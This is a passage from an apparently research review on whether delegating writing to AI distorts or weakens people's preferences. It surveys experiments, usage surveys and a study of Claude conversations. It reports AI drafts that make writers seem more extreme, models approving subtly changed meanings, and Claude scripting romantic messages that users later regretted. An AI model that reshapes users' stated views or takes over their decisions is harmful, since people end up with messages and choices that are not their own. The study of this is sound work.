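The reranking results also count somewhat against the idea that writers preferred the AI's paragraphs for their accuracy. Writers liked the AI's paragraphs less when reranking brought their position closer to the one in the writers' own text. If accuracy had been the main attraction, they should have liked them more. However, reranking also made the paragraphs less clear, which could explain the drop. It used the writer's own paragraph as the standard too, and that paragraph may not have stated the writer's view accurately.

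The best evidence comes from comparing readers' impressions with what writers say about themselves, rather than with the paragraphs they wrote. Röttger and colleagues asked writers and readers some of the same questions about the writers, such as how confident the writers were. They found that AI assistance made readers' impressions less accurate, so on average the AI's version did not correct a false impression given by the writer's own words.

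This is a good reason to doubt that a writer's approval of a text shows the text is accurate, but some writers may have found a better statement of their view even if most did not. People may also use the scales differently when they rate themselves than when they rate a stranger. And a reader can misjudge how confident a writer is while still understanding what she wants the government to do.

### Telling better expression from mistaken approval

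Researchers could get closer to an answer by asking about specific choices instead of general impressions. Before the resident writes anything, they would ask her whether she would accept clearing the strip, whether she would still accept it if the footpath had to be removed, and which of her reasons matters most. Some readers would then see her own comment, others would see the AI's version, and both groups would try to predict her answers. If the AI's version expresses her preference better, its readers should make fewer mistakes. The researchers would need her answers in advance because, as the experiments on attitude shifts showed, working with an AI can change what people think.

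They could also test how reliable her approval is by planting an error. The AI's draft might say that she would accept the strip only if the council built a new school, a condition she never stated. If most writers remove such errors, their approval of the other drafts is evidence that those drafts reflect their opinions, but it is very weak evidence if most leave the errors in and still say that the draft reflects their opinion.

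Good prose may make such errors harder to spot. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed one qualification in each of 80 passages, for example from "often" to "always", and asked four AI models whether the passage still meant the same. They wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when another model had also reworded the text around it. One model flagged the change to "always" as "minor" but still approved the passage.

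Giving the models a short checklist covering qualifications, frequency and certainty cut the wrong approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points. Kaliutau tested AI models, and people might do better or worse. But the resident could use a specification as a similar checklist. She could check whether each draft opposes full clearance and accepts the strip only if the footpath stays, which is easier to judge than whether the draft reflects her opinion.

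### Writers who already knew what they thought

In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, writers rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a full paragraph before they saw any AI text. If writing helps people form a preference, it could already have done so by then. The experiment therefore tests how well an AI states a view that someone already has. It doesn't show whether people would have reached the same view if the AI had written first.

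This order should also have made distortion easier to notice, because the writers could compare the AI's paragraph with their own. Someone who sends an AI a one-line request can compare the draft only with what she has worked out in her head, so she may catch even fewer errors than these writers did.

Writers might be more careful when the text matters to them, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for evidence of this in reviews of papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference. The conference banned AI-generated reviews, and senior colleagues could see the reviewers' names, so reviewers had good reasons to make sure their reviews reflected what they thought. Among papers that had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to an AI, the average score was 4.43 out of 10 in the reviews attributed to AI and 4.13 in those written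 by people. The reviews attributed to AI also commented less often on how clearly the paper was written. But nobody knows what the reviewers who used AI would have written themselves, and they may have been more generous or less careful to begin with.

To test whether AI affects how people form preferences as well as how they state them, researchers could change the order of steps in the original experiment. Half of the writers, chosen at random, would write their own paragraph before seeing the AI's, and the other half would see the AI's first. A week later, everyone would answer the same detailed questions about what they want. If writers who saw the AI's paragraph first gave less settled answers, or answers closer to that paragraph, the AI would have affected their preferences as well as the wording.

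## Experiments that test people after the AI is taken away

Researchers need to test people without the AI to learn whether those who delegate their writing become less able to do something alone. The experiments on slanted suggestions and distorted texts can't show this.

In most experiments with an unaided test, researchers randomly choose who may use an AI. Everyone works on the same task for a while, then takes a test without AI. The test scores of the people who never had the AI show how well the others would probably have done if they had never used it.

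A low score could mean that people lost a skill or that they never learned it, depending on what they could do beforehand. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls the first deskilling and the second "never-skilling". The doctors who found fewer growths after an AI tool arrived may have been deskilled. But a one-hour experiment that teaches something new can only show that people learned less than they would have without AI.

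*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) groups together several experiments that randomised access to AI but not how people used it. These experiments show what happens when people are free to use AI, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular way of using it, because people chose that for themselves.

Even keeping AI away from the control group can be difficult. In a pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did after stricter warnings, and the researchers eventually switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

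### Memory research before chatbots

Psychologists were studying the after-effects of cognitive offloading long before ChatGPT. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) summarises the general finding that people perform better while they have an aid but may do worse when it is gone.

The best-known example is a 2011 paper by Betsy Sparrow and colleagues. In one experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who expected the computer to save the statements later remembered fewer of them than those who expected it to erase them. Another experiment seemed to show that hard questions make people think of computers. That result failed to replicate in 2018, when a large team repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. This doesn't count directly against the memory finding, which came from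 a different experiment.

A 2021 study by Sandra Grinschgl and colleagues suggests that the effect of relying on an aid on memory depends partly on what people are trying to do. Participants copied patterns on a screen and could look back at the original. When looking back took longer, they did it less, copied less efficiently and remembered the patterns better. But people who had to look back constantly remembered almost as much if they knew a memory test was coming.

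Forgetting something that a computer has saved is often harmless. The resident doesn't need to memorize her comment, as long as she knows what she wants from the council. So these experiments bear only indirectly on whether AI weakens people's ability to form and state preferences, and the most famous experiment on AI and writing has the same limitation.

### Remembering one's own essay

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one without any tools. Everyone wrote in three sessions while electrodes on their heads recorded electrical activity in the brain (electroencephalography, or EEG).

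The researchers used the recordings to measure connectivity, or how strongly the signals at different electrodes were related. Connectivity was strongest among people who wrote without tools and weakest among those who used ChatGPT. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them a few minutes later.

People understandably struggle to quote sentences they didn't write, but they may still remember the argument and agree with it. The brain recordings from these sessions were made while people had ChatGPT, so they don't show what people could do without it.

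Only 18 people completed the fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed reduced brain connectivity in two frequency ranges, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as a sign that these writers were not fully engaged. The researchers use the term "cognitive debt" for the harm they think builds up in this way.

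This is weak evidence of a lasting loss. No group wrote without tools in all four sessions, so the former ChatGPT users had no proper comparison group in the fourth. Those users were writing without tools for the first time in the experiment, which might have affected the recordings even if ChatGPT had not harmed them. Participants also wrote about topics from earlier sessions, so familiarity could have affected both groups.

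Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study with this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also criticise the analysis of the brain recordings, because Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without explaining how they chose them or exactly how they corrected for running so many. With the usual 5% threshold and no correction, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 significant results even if there were no real differences.

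Even a real difference in connectivity would be hard to interpret because, as Stanković and colleagues point out, it could reflect lower motivation, a different strategy or shifts in attention. The pattern was also not entirely consistent. By one count, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections in one frequency range than the group without tools.

Their criticism of the recall results is more straightforward. Kosmyna and colleagues report in one part of the paper that, in the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had just switched to ChatGPT, but they report the opposite in the discussion. In the earlier comparison, people who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as people who used no tool, so relying on an outside tool doesn't seem to harm recall in itself.

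On the website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues call their findings preliminary and acknowledge that they didn't separate coming up with ideas from writing them down. The experiment therefore can't help decide between Galbraith's account, in which producing sentences brings out new ideas, and accounts that give more weight to planning.

### Learning about a topic

Contractor and Reyes ran a larger writing experiment, with a more encouraging result. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly assigned some students to be allowed to use AI. Those students had a ChatGPT account open on their computers, and about 68% of them used it.

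Everyone then took a short multiple-choice test without AI. The control group answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and students who had earlier been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher. Some of this gain came from cheating, because those students were more likely to break the rules of the test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the gain.

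A week later, all the students took a longer test with new questions and without AI. Those who had been allowed to use AI the week before were still 5.1 points ahead, about 76% of their earlier lead. The lead was again 0.27 standard deviations, because scores on the longer test were less spread out.

The students also wrote a new essay on the same topic that day, without AI or other resources. Graders didn't know who had used AI the week before. They gave the students who had been allowed to use it higher marks for style and clarity (by 0.30 standard deviations) and for answering the question (by 0.26). Marks for overall quality were 0.20 higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

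Students with access to AI spent about 12% less time writing than the control group and 10% more time reading and searching. This counts against a simple version of the view that writing is thinking, in which less time writing always means less understanding. But the students with AI still spent nearly half their time writing, and reading may matter more for a test of facts about carbon capture than for a decision about a forest.

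The students also judged the effect of AI fairly accurately. Those allowed to use it thought, on average, that it had raised their score on the second test by 3.8 points. The control group guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25.2. Participants in the experiments on slanted suggestions mostly denied that the AI had influenced them, so people may find it easier to notice what an AI has taught them than a change in their opinions.

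### Students who had the AI write for them

The gain varied with how students used ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes used an LLM to classify the students' conversations. It classified 49% of AI users as working with the AI, such as by asking it to explain a concept, and 32% as having the AI do the work, such as drafting the essay. Most of the rest did both or asked about something else.

Students who had the AI do the work wrote better essays than the control group while they had it, by 0.54 standard deviations. A week later, writing alone, they did no better than the control group (the difference was 0.02). Students who worked with the AI gained almost nothing in essay quality at first. A week later they were 0.22 standard deviations ahead of the control group, but that difference could be due to chance.

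After the AI was taken away, the students who had delegated their essays ended up level with the control group. They lost the advantage the AI had given them, which fits the common worry that AI improves the text while the writer learns nothing. But the results don't show that they lost any ability of their own.

The students also chose how to use ChatGPT, so those who had it write their essays may already have been less interested in the topic. There were probably only a little more than 20 students in that group. To learn whether drafting with AI caused the difference, the researchers would have needed to assign some students to use the AI for writing and others to ask it for explanations.

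### Learning a programming tool

In Shen and Tamkin's main experiment, programmers with access to AI learned less than those without it. All 52 participants had at least a year's experience with the programming language Python. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution.

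Participants took a quiz without AI immediately afterwards. The group that had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations). Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, gives the average scores as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without it. The AI group was not reliably faster at the task before the quiz either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

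The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for people with AI) and had to fix them. To fix some of the errors, they had to understand how Trio works.

The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups. Four people had the assistant write everything, and they averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, which took them longer, and they averaged 24%. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they averaged 65%, close to the score of people without AI.

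People who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but their quiz scores were not notably different. If the same is true of prose, the resident would gain little from retyping an AI's draft, or from changing a few words as she goes.

These groups were tiny and people chose their own way of working, so the differences between them are only suggestive. The difference between people with and without AI is better evidence. But the experiment lasted about an hour, and the researchers had told everyone to finish as fast as they could, which may have encouraged people to accept code without studying it.

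### Giving up on a problem

Liu and colleagues measured effort as well as performance. In their first experiment, people solved 12 problems with fractions, alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so someone could type "answer?" and get the solution at once. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, with no penalty for skipping or for wrong answers.

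People who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But this comparison was probably unfair, because the control group had likely lost many of its weakest members. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and anyone with an AI could easily solve three. After all exclusions, the control group had shrunk from 163 people to 120, and the AI group only from 191 to 185.

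The second experiment fixed this by testing people on easy problems before they had the AI. It also gave the control group a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost something before the final problems. Among the 585 people analyzed, the gap was much smaller. Those who had used the AI solved 71% of the final problems, and the control group solved 77%. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, 10% compared with 7%, but that difference could be due to chance.

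In a third experiment, 168 people answered questions about short texts. People who had used the AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. The researchers counted any answer given in less than five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the text that quickly.

These experiments are good evidence that people do somewhat worse right after an AI stops helping them. The evidence that they give up more often is weaker, because the best-controlled experiment with fractions didn't reliably show this.

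Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for people giving up. Getting answers in seconds may make ordinary effort feel slow, and people who never struggle alone may not learn what they are capable of. Either could matter to the resident. Deciding whether to clear the strip takes effort, and if she is used to getting a finished text immediately, she may be more likely not to decide. But she cares about the forest, whereas the participants were paid a fixed amount to solve fractions and had little reason to persist.

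In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said that they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. Asking for answers may not have caused this gap, because the two groups may already have differed in skill or motivation. People who had AI but said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for the control group, although both groups had worked without AI. The most likely reason is that the people who ignored the AI were better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, even though the short test at the start hadn't shown a reliable difference.

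### Why the results disagree

The main experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Task with AI | Time of unaided test | What researchers measured | Result after using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Writing essays | After three sessions, over four months | Brain activity and recall | Weaker connectivity; contradictory results on recall |
| Contractor and Reyes | Learning a topic and writing an essay | Immediately and a week later | Knowledge and essay quality | More knowledge, somewhat better essays |
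| Shen and Tamkin | Programming with an unfamiliar library | Immediately | Understanding and debugging | Lower scores |
| Liu and colleagues | Fractions and reading questions | Immediately | Correct answers and skipping | Fewer correct answers; more skipping in two of three experiments |

The delay before the test can't explain the benefit Contractor and Reyes found, because their students were already ahead on the test right after the task. The delay could explain part of the harm Liu and colleagues found if boredom caused it. They acknowledge that they don't know how long the effect lasts.

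A better explanation is that in the fractions and programming experiments, the AI could do exactly the work that participants were later tested on without it. The Middlebury students could have the AI write their essays, but their multiple-choice test was about the topic, gene editing, which the AI could help them learn by explaining it.

People also used the AI differently. The Middlebury students most commonly used it to explain concepts, while most of the people solving fractions mainly wanted answers. The incentives may have contributed, since the students earned tickets in a lottery for correct answers and good essays, whereas Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of how well they did.

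Other experiments fit this explanation reasonably well. Contractor and Reyes compare their result with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments, and find an average benefit of 0.18 standard deviations. High-school students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot later scored 0.19 lower than students without one, while an AI tutor based on a course's textbook raised exam results by 0.34. The average mixes very different uses of AI, so it is not a safe guide to the effect on someone who has an AI write her letters.

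Experiments on writing don't show a clear loss of ability. Contractor and Reyes cite one in which people who had used AI while learning to write cover letters did 0.41 standard deviations better than a control group a day later. In another, cited by Shen and Tamkin, AI improved people's Facebook posts, performance reviews and emails, but the improvement didn't carry over to tasks they then did alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a study of 117 people in which ChatGPT raised essay scores without detectably affecting what people learned. They also monitored their own work less while they had ChatGPT.

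All these experiments are short compared with the years over which someone might stop writing for herself. Most participants also used a chat assistant and had to decide what to ask it. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from AI agents that carry out a whole task with little human involvement, but their experiment didn't include any.

### Writing first and using AI second

If the danger comes from letting the AI do the thinking, people might protect themselves by writing something of their own before they use it. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) studied a related safeguard, limiting how much help people could get. In the study, 24 students wrote a short essay on whether colleges should encourage students to study what interests them instead of what is likely to lead to a job. The students were randomly assigned, eight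 to a group, to have no LLM, up to three prompts with short replies, or unlimited prompts.

Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. Essay quality was similar in all the groups. Students with unlimited access took the longest, about 30 minutes on average, compared with 22.5 minutes for students who wrote alone.

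The study's only evidence about the order of writing and using AI comes from what students chose to do. In both groups with an LLM, six of the eight students began writing by themselves and then asked for help, so the researchers can't compare people who wrote first with people who used the LLM first. They also didn't test anyone later without AI, so the study doesn't show whether either limit protected an ability. The limited chatbot was also instructed to offer general guidance and encourage students to develop their own ideas, which might explain the difference in ownership better than the number of prompts does.

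The fourth session of Kosmyna and colleagues' experiment comes closer to comparing the effects of writing alone first and using ChatGPT first. People who had written three essays alone before they used ChatGPT reportedly had better recall and more widespread brain activity than those who had started with ChatGPT. But during that session the first group was using ChatGPT while the second was writing alone, and the contradictory reports about quoting make the recall result hard to use.

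Results from Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers suggest that whether people use AI before or after thinking for themselves may not matter much by itself. Two people had the assistant write the code first, then questioned it until they understood the result. They averaged 86% on the quiz, the highest of the six groups. Four people started by asking one or two questions but ended up delegating everything, and they averaged 35%. These groups are too small for the averages to prove much, but they show that someone can use AI first and still learn a lot.

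Order could matter more for preferences than for programming. A programmer can check her understanding of the AI's code by running it. If the resident reads a draft that opposes all clearance, she has no similar way to discover that she would have accepted the strip. By then the draft may also have influenced her view, as slanted suggestions did in other experiments. If she chose between the options before opening the AI, she could at least compare the draft with her choice.

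Writing first would not solve every problem, though. The British writers had their own full paragraph to compare with the AI's, and still approved texts that made them seem more extreme.

### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments measured whether people could form a preference after the AI was gone. Christenson and colleagues chose the closest topic, since their students had to take a position on what colleges should do. But the researchers graded the essays and asked about ownership. They didn't ask whether students had settled on a position or would hold the same one a week later.

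The results on programming may be analogous to writing. People learned by running into errors, and the AI removed most of the errors along with the work. Someone who writes about a decision can similarly discover that two of her paragraphs contradict each other, but she may not discover this if the AI gives her a smooth draft. However, a computer reports an error whether or not the programmer is looking for it, while a writer has to notice a contradiction herself. Many people who write alone may never notice it, in which case they would lose less by delegating.

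Liu and colleagues' measure of skipping would be easy to adapt. Researchers could have some people make a series of decisions with an AI that drafts their statements, and have others write their own. Everyone would then face an unfamiliar decision without AI, such as whether a library should open on Sundays or buy more books. Besides asking for a ranking, the researchers could record how often people left the question undecided or took the option listed first. If people who had delegated their statements did this more often, and still did so weeks later, that would be evidence of a weaker ability to form preferences. The researchers would also have to exclude people who had thought about the question and had no preference.

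## Surveys and records of how people use AI to write

Most of the experiments that tested people without AI lasted about an hour, and the researchers chose the task. Surveys and usage records cover people writing about their own jobs, complaints and relationships. But they rarely have a control group, so they are better evidence of what people delegate to AI than of how delegating affects them.

### Requests for drafts and requests for edits

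Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025 in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Writing was one of the three most common topics, and the most common at work. They count editing, summarising and translating as writing, along with producing emails and documents (quoted in National Review). Users asked ChatGPT to change text they provided in about two-thirds of the writing requests, and to produce new text in the rest. The United Nations University concludes that ChatGPT is "more editor than author".

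OpenAI (2026) still listed writing among the top uses of ChatGPT in mid-2026. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that writing made up about 38% of work-related conversations in an Australian sample and 40% in OpenAI's global data. The global data exclude company accounts, so they probably understate business use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges.

Office workers also seem to ask for edits more than for drafts. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent to Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat in one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter asked for edits to a text. In an earlier sample, the share of prompts asking to refine content rose from less than 22% in June 2025 to 28.5% in September, while the share asking for new content stayed about the same. Property workers asked for refinements in 38% of their prompts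 and for new content in 11%. Among software developers and IT staff, the figures were 17% and 7%.

These figures count requests and don't measure how much of the final text the AI wrote. An AI asked to improve a letter can replace every sentence in it. If someone asks for a draft, then asks in separate messages for it to be shorter, warmer and less formal, three of the four requests are for edits, although the AI wrote all of the text. Counts and colleagues classified one randomly chosen prompt from each conversation, so they would probably have labeled this conversation as refinement.

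Some smaller studies recorded the writing as well as the requests. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people wrote stories with an AI. Of their requests, 38% were for edits, 30% were for whole stories, and only 3% were for help with spelling or grammar. *NIRVANA* (2026) sorted students by how they had used ChatGPT for an essay. Some kept almost none of its text, some mixed its text with their own, some relied on an essay it had generated, and some wrote their own text first and later replaced it with ChatGPT's.

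Students in this last group had already had a chance to work out a position, although anyone who saw only their finished essays might think they had done no writing. Many of the people who asked ChatGPT to edit their text had also had that chance. Requests for new text are therefore more worrying for how people form preferences, but even for these requests, the counts don't show who decided what the text should achieve. Other researchers have studied that question by tracking who sets the requirements.

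According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, and had tried twice as many different tasks. They may be growing dependent on it, or they may just have found more things it does well.

### What people report about their own thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at least once a week and gave 936 examples of using it at work. According to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025), workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output. Those with more confidence in their own skills reported more critical thinking, which they used to check the AI's answers, refine them and fit them into their work.

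The survey measured how people described their thinking, and people who think equally hard could describe it differently. Suppose two employees each have an AI draft a letter to a supplier. One trusts the AI, reads her letter, agrees with it and sends it. The other expects mistakes, finds a wrong delivery date and corrects it. They may have read equally carefully, but when they answer a survey a month later, only the second remembers making an effort. An employee who likes to think of herself as careful may also report both that she distrusts AI and that she thinks hard, because both answers fit her view of herself.

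Thinking less may also be reasonable. Microsoft Research, which worked on the survey, says people may check output less critically when they consider a task low-stakes and more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. Someone who saves her attention for the letters that matter has lost nothing important. The forest comment would be a problem only if the resident treated it as another routine email.

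Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, used surveys and interviews to study 666 people. Those who used AI tools more often tended to score lower on critical thinking and report more cognitive offloading. Gerlich's statistical analysis suggests that offloading explains the link, but the study was correlational, so it can't establish which came first.

For example, a student who has always found it tiring to compare two arguments may score badly on questions that require it and, for the same reason, let a chatbot write her essays. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish her from a student whose reasoning got worse because she used a chatbot. Age could also explain part of the link, since younger participants relied more on AI and scored lower. The randomised experiments with unaided tests avoid this problem.

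Neither survey included a question about whether people knew what they wanted. Critical thinking is relevant because someone who questions a draft is more likely to notice that it makes the wrong request. But a person can check every fact in a letter without considering whether she wants to send it.

### How researchers rated 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied a random sample of about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, Claude's developer. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used AI models rather than people to review the conversations. A small model screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233.

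Two of the ratings relate to preferences. One, "value judgment distortion potential", is high when users let the AI make moral judgements for them or decide what they value. A conversation is rated mild if the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion but makes the final decision, moderate if the user treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong, and severe if the user does this systematically, for example by saying "I only trust your ethical guidance".

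"Action distortion potential" is high when users leave the AI to make decisions or take actions that involve their values. Asking "should I send this now?" is rated mild. Regularly asking what to do, or having the AI write important personal messages with little input, is moderate, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life is severe. Delegating writing counts only if the topic involves the user's values. If an AI writes a student's whole science paper, the rating is "none", but a paper for an ethics class counts as mild.

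Both ratings measure how much a user hands over, not whether the result departs from what the user wanted, which is why Sharma and colleagues call what they measure "potential". They compare the user to a patient whose doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows. The doctor could mislead the patient, but most doctors may never do so. If an AI wrote the resident's whole comment, the conversation could receive the same rating whether the AI got her position right or wrong.

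Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Rating | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates were much higher for personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one of three ratings, the third of which concerns false beliefs about the world. The figure was below 1% for software development, the most common topic.

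The ratings are fairly rough. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time. It was within one level 96% of the time, but one level separates a user who asks for advice from one who regularly hands over decisions. Severe cases are so rare that even a tiny share of wrong ratings could account for much of their total. The count could also be too low, because in a separate test the screening model threw out about 12% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential.

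### Scripted messages and regret

When users handed over actions to the AI, it most often wrote them a complete script, and the scripts were most often about personal relationships. In one group of conversations, users had Claude write romantic messages across 50 to more than 100 exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". Users sent the messages with little or no change, then came back to ask what to say next. Anthropic points out that users asked for these scripts and Claude did not push them on anyone.

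Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately and told Claude so, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In all, the researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%). They think the true number is higher, because people who regret a message may not go back and tell the AI.

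These cases are the closest the usage records come to direct evidence that delegated writing misstates what people want. "It wasn't me" suggests that the words didn't fit the person who sent them. But many of the messages also led to rejection, a break in contact or a worse argument, and people regret messages that go badly even when they wrote them themselves. The remarks also come from an AI model's summaries of the conversations, which used illustrative quotes instead of literal ones, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the summaries were not always faithful.

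The regret is also mildly reassuring about users' ability to form preferences. A user who says she should have trusted her intuition had one, and could recognise afterwards that the message went against it. But users who could no longer recognise such a conflict would not appear in this kind of record, because they would have no regret to report.

### Higher ratings and a rise over time

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They found that conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held across topics, so the difference isn't just due to users rating relationship advice more highly than computer code. The share was well below average in conversations with signs that users had acted on a script and regretted it.

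The simplest explanation is that people who ask for a message like getting one, and often rate it before they learn how the recipient reacts. This resembles the experiment in which British writers preferred an AI's paragraph that made them seem more extreme. However, the ratings don't show whether users who received a message to send would have been just as pleased if Claude had asked them what they wanted to say.

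Training AI models to get more thumbs up might lead them to take over more of users' decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite Claude to take over the user's judgement, and had it produce up to 32 replies to each. Picking the highest-scoring replies changed little about how often Claude did so.

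Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise took several months, so they can't fully explain it. Personal topics also became more common, but that can't fully explain the rise either, because the share rose within those topics too.

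The researchers can't say what caused the rise. People may have become more comfortable telling an AI about their problems. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, as models got better at basic tasks, fewer people would have had reason to complain about failed code, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the sample even if people used AI the same way as before.

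### What the conversations can't show

Severe cases of either kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand Claude conversations, but because so many people use AI, this could still mean thousands of conversations a day. Nobody knows how many users in the moderate cases ended up with a message or a judgement they would reject on reflection.

Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in their main sample of someone adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own. They rightly add that this could happen without the person noticing. Their method was also poorly suited to finding such cases, because they could find no true example to check it against while developing it. However, they do report how users rated such cases in the feedback data, so the software must have flagged some there, though it is hard to know what those were without a confirmed example. The study therefore doesn't show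 that AI changes what people value, but it also gives little reason to think that it doesn't.

The study can't show a loss of ability, because it looked at each conversation separately. One example given to the AI model that rated the conversations shows why this matters. A professional asks whether to send a client a project update, then whether Wednesday or Thursday morning is better, then whether to send it at 11 or at 3. The professional explains, "I just want to confirm with you, because my gut keeps telling me otherwise."

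The professional may have stopped trusting their own preferences, or may be an anxious person who has always behaved this way and used to turn to colleagues or friends instead of AI. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how the professional made such decisions a year earlier, or how they would make them now without the AI. The claim in the summary of the romantic messages that users kept returning "without developing independent communication capacity" goes beyond what a single conversation can reveal.

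### When AI helps people ask for what they want

AI can also help someone who knows what she wants but can't say it effectively. In *Large Language Models Can Enhance Persuasion Through Linguistic Feature Alignment*, Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim ran AI-detection software on more than 820,000 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. They found that likely LLM use rose sharply soon after ChatGPT came out, and that complaints probably written with an LLM were more likely to win some form of relief from the company.

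This is also a correlation, and it has other possible explanations besides reverse causation. A customer who thinks of using ChatGPT may be more organised, and so more likely to have kept her receipts. Detection software also makes mistakes, and may classify a lawyer's formal prose as AI-written. But Shin and Kim also ran preregistered experiments, which supported the idea that LLMs make complaints more persuasive by improving the writing.

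A complaint to a bank is an easy case for delegation. Someone whose bank has charged her twice already knows she wants her money back. The hard part is stating the request so that the bank acts on it, and a refund is better evidence of success than her approval of the draft. But someone who asks an AI how to answer a former partner may not have decided whether she wants the partner back, and help with the reply could settle that before she has considered it.

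Still, a complaint can win a refund even if it misstates what the customer meant. A customer who wants a fee refunded may not mind if the AI makes her sound angrier than she is, but she might mind if it added a threat to close an account she wanted to keep.

People who write in a second language may have more to gain from AI. Translation was the most common specific task in the Australian sample, at about 9% of conversations. According to OpenAI, more than half of ChatGPT's users mainly use a language other than English. Suppose the resident has a neighbour who grew up speaking Portuguese. In English he might write only that he is against cutting down trees, because he can't phrase the condition about the footpath. If he writes the comment in Portuguese and has an AI translate it, the translation can include the condition.

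Many second-language writers use AI for more than translation. *Product vs. Process* (2025) examined 39 compositions by students of English as a foreign language who used chatbots. AI-generated text made up 83.7% of a composition on average, and at least 52.8% of every composition. Half of the students made five or fewer edits to that text in their own words. The study doesn't show whether the compositions said what the students meant, or whether the students could have said it better alone.

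A second-language writer may also find it harder to check the AI's English. If the AI makes reluctant acceptance of clearing the strip sound like support, a careful, fluent reader of English will probably notice. The neighbour may not, even though he knows exactly what he wants. He could have the English translated back into Portuguese, preferably by a different AI, and compare it with what he wrote.

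## Studies of who decides the details when people instruct AI

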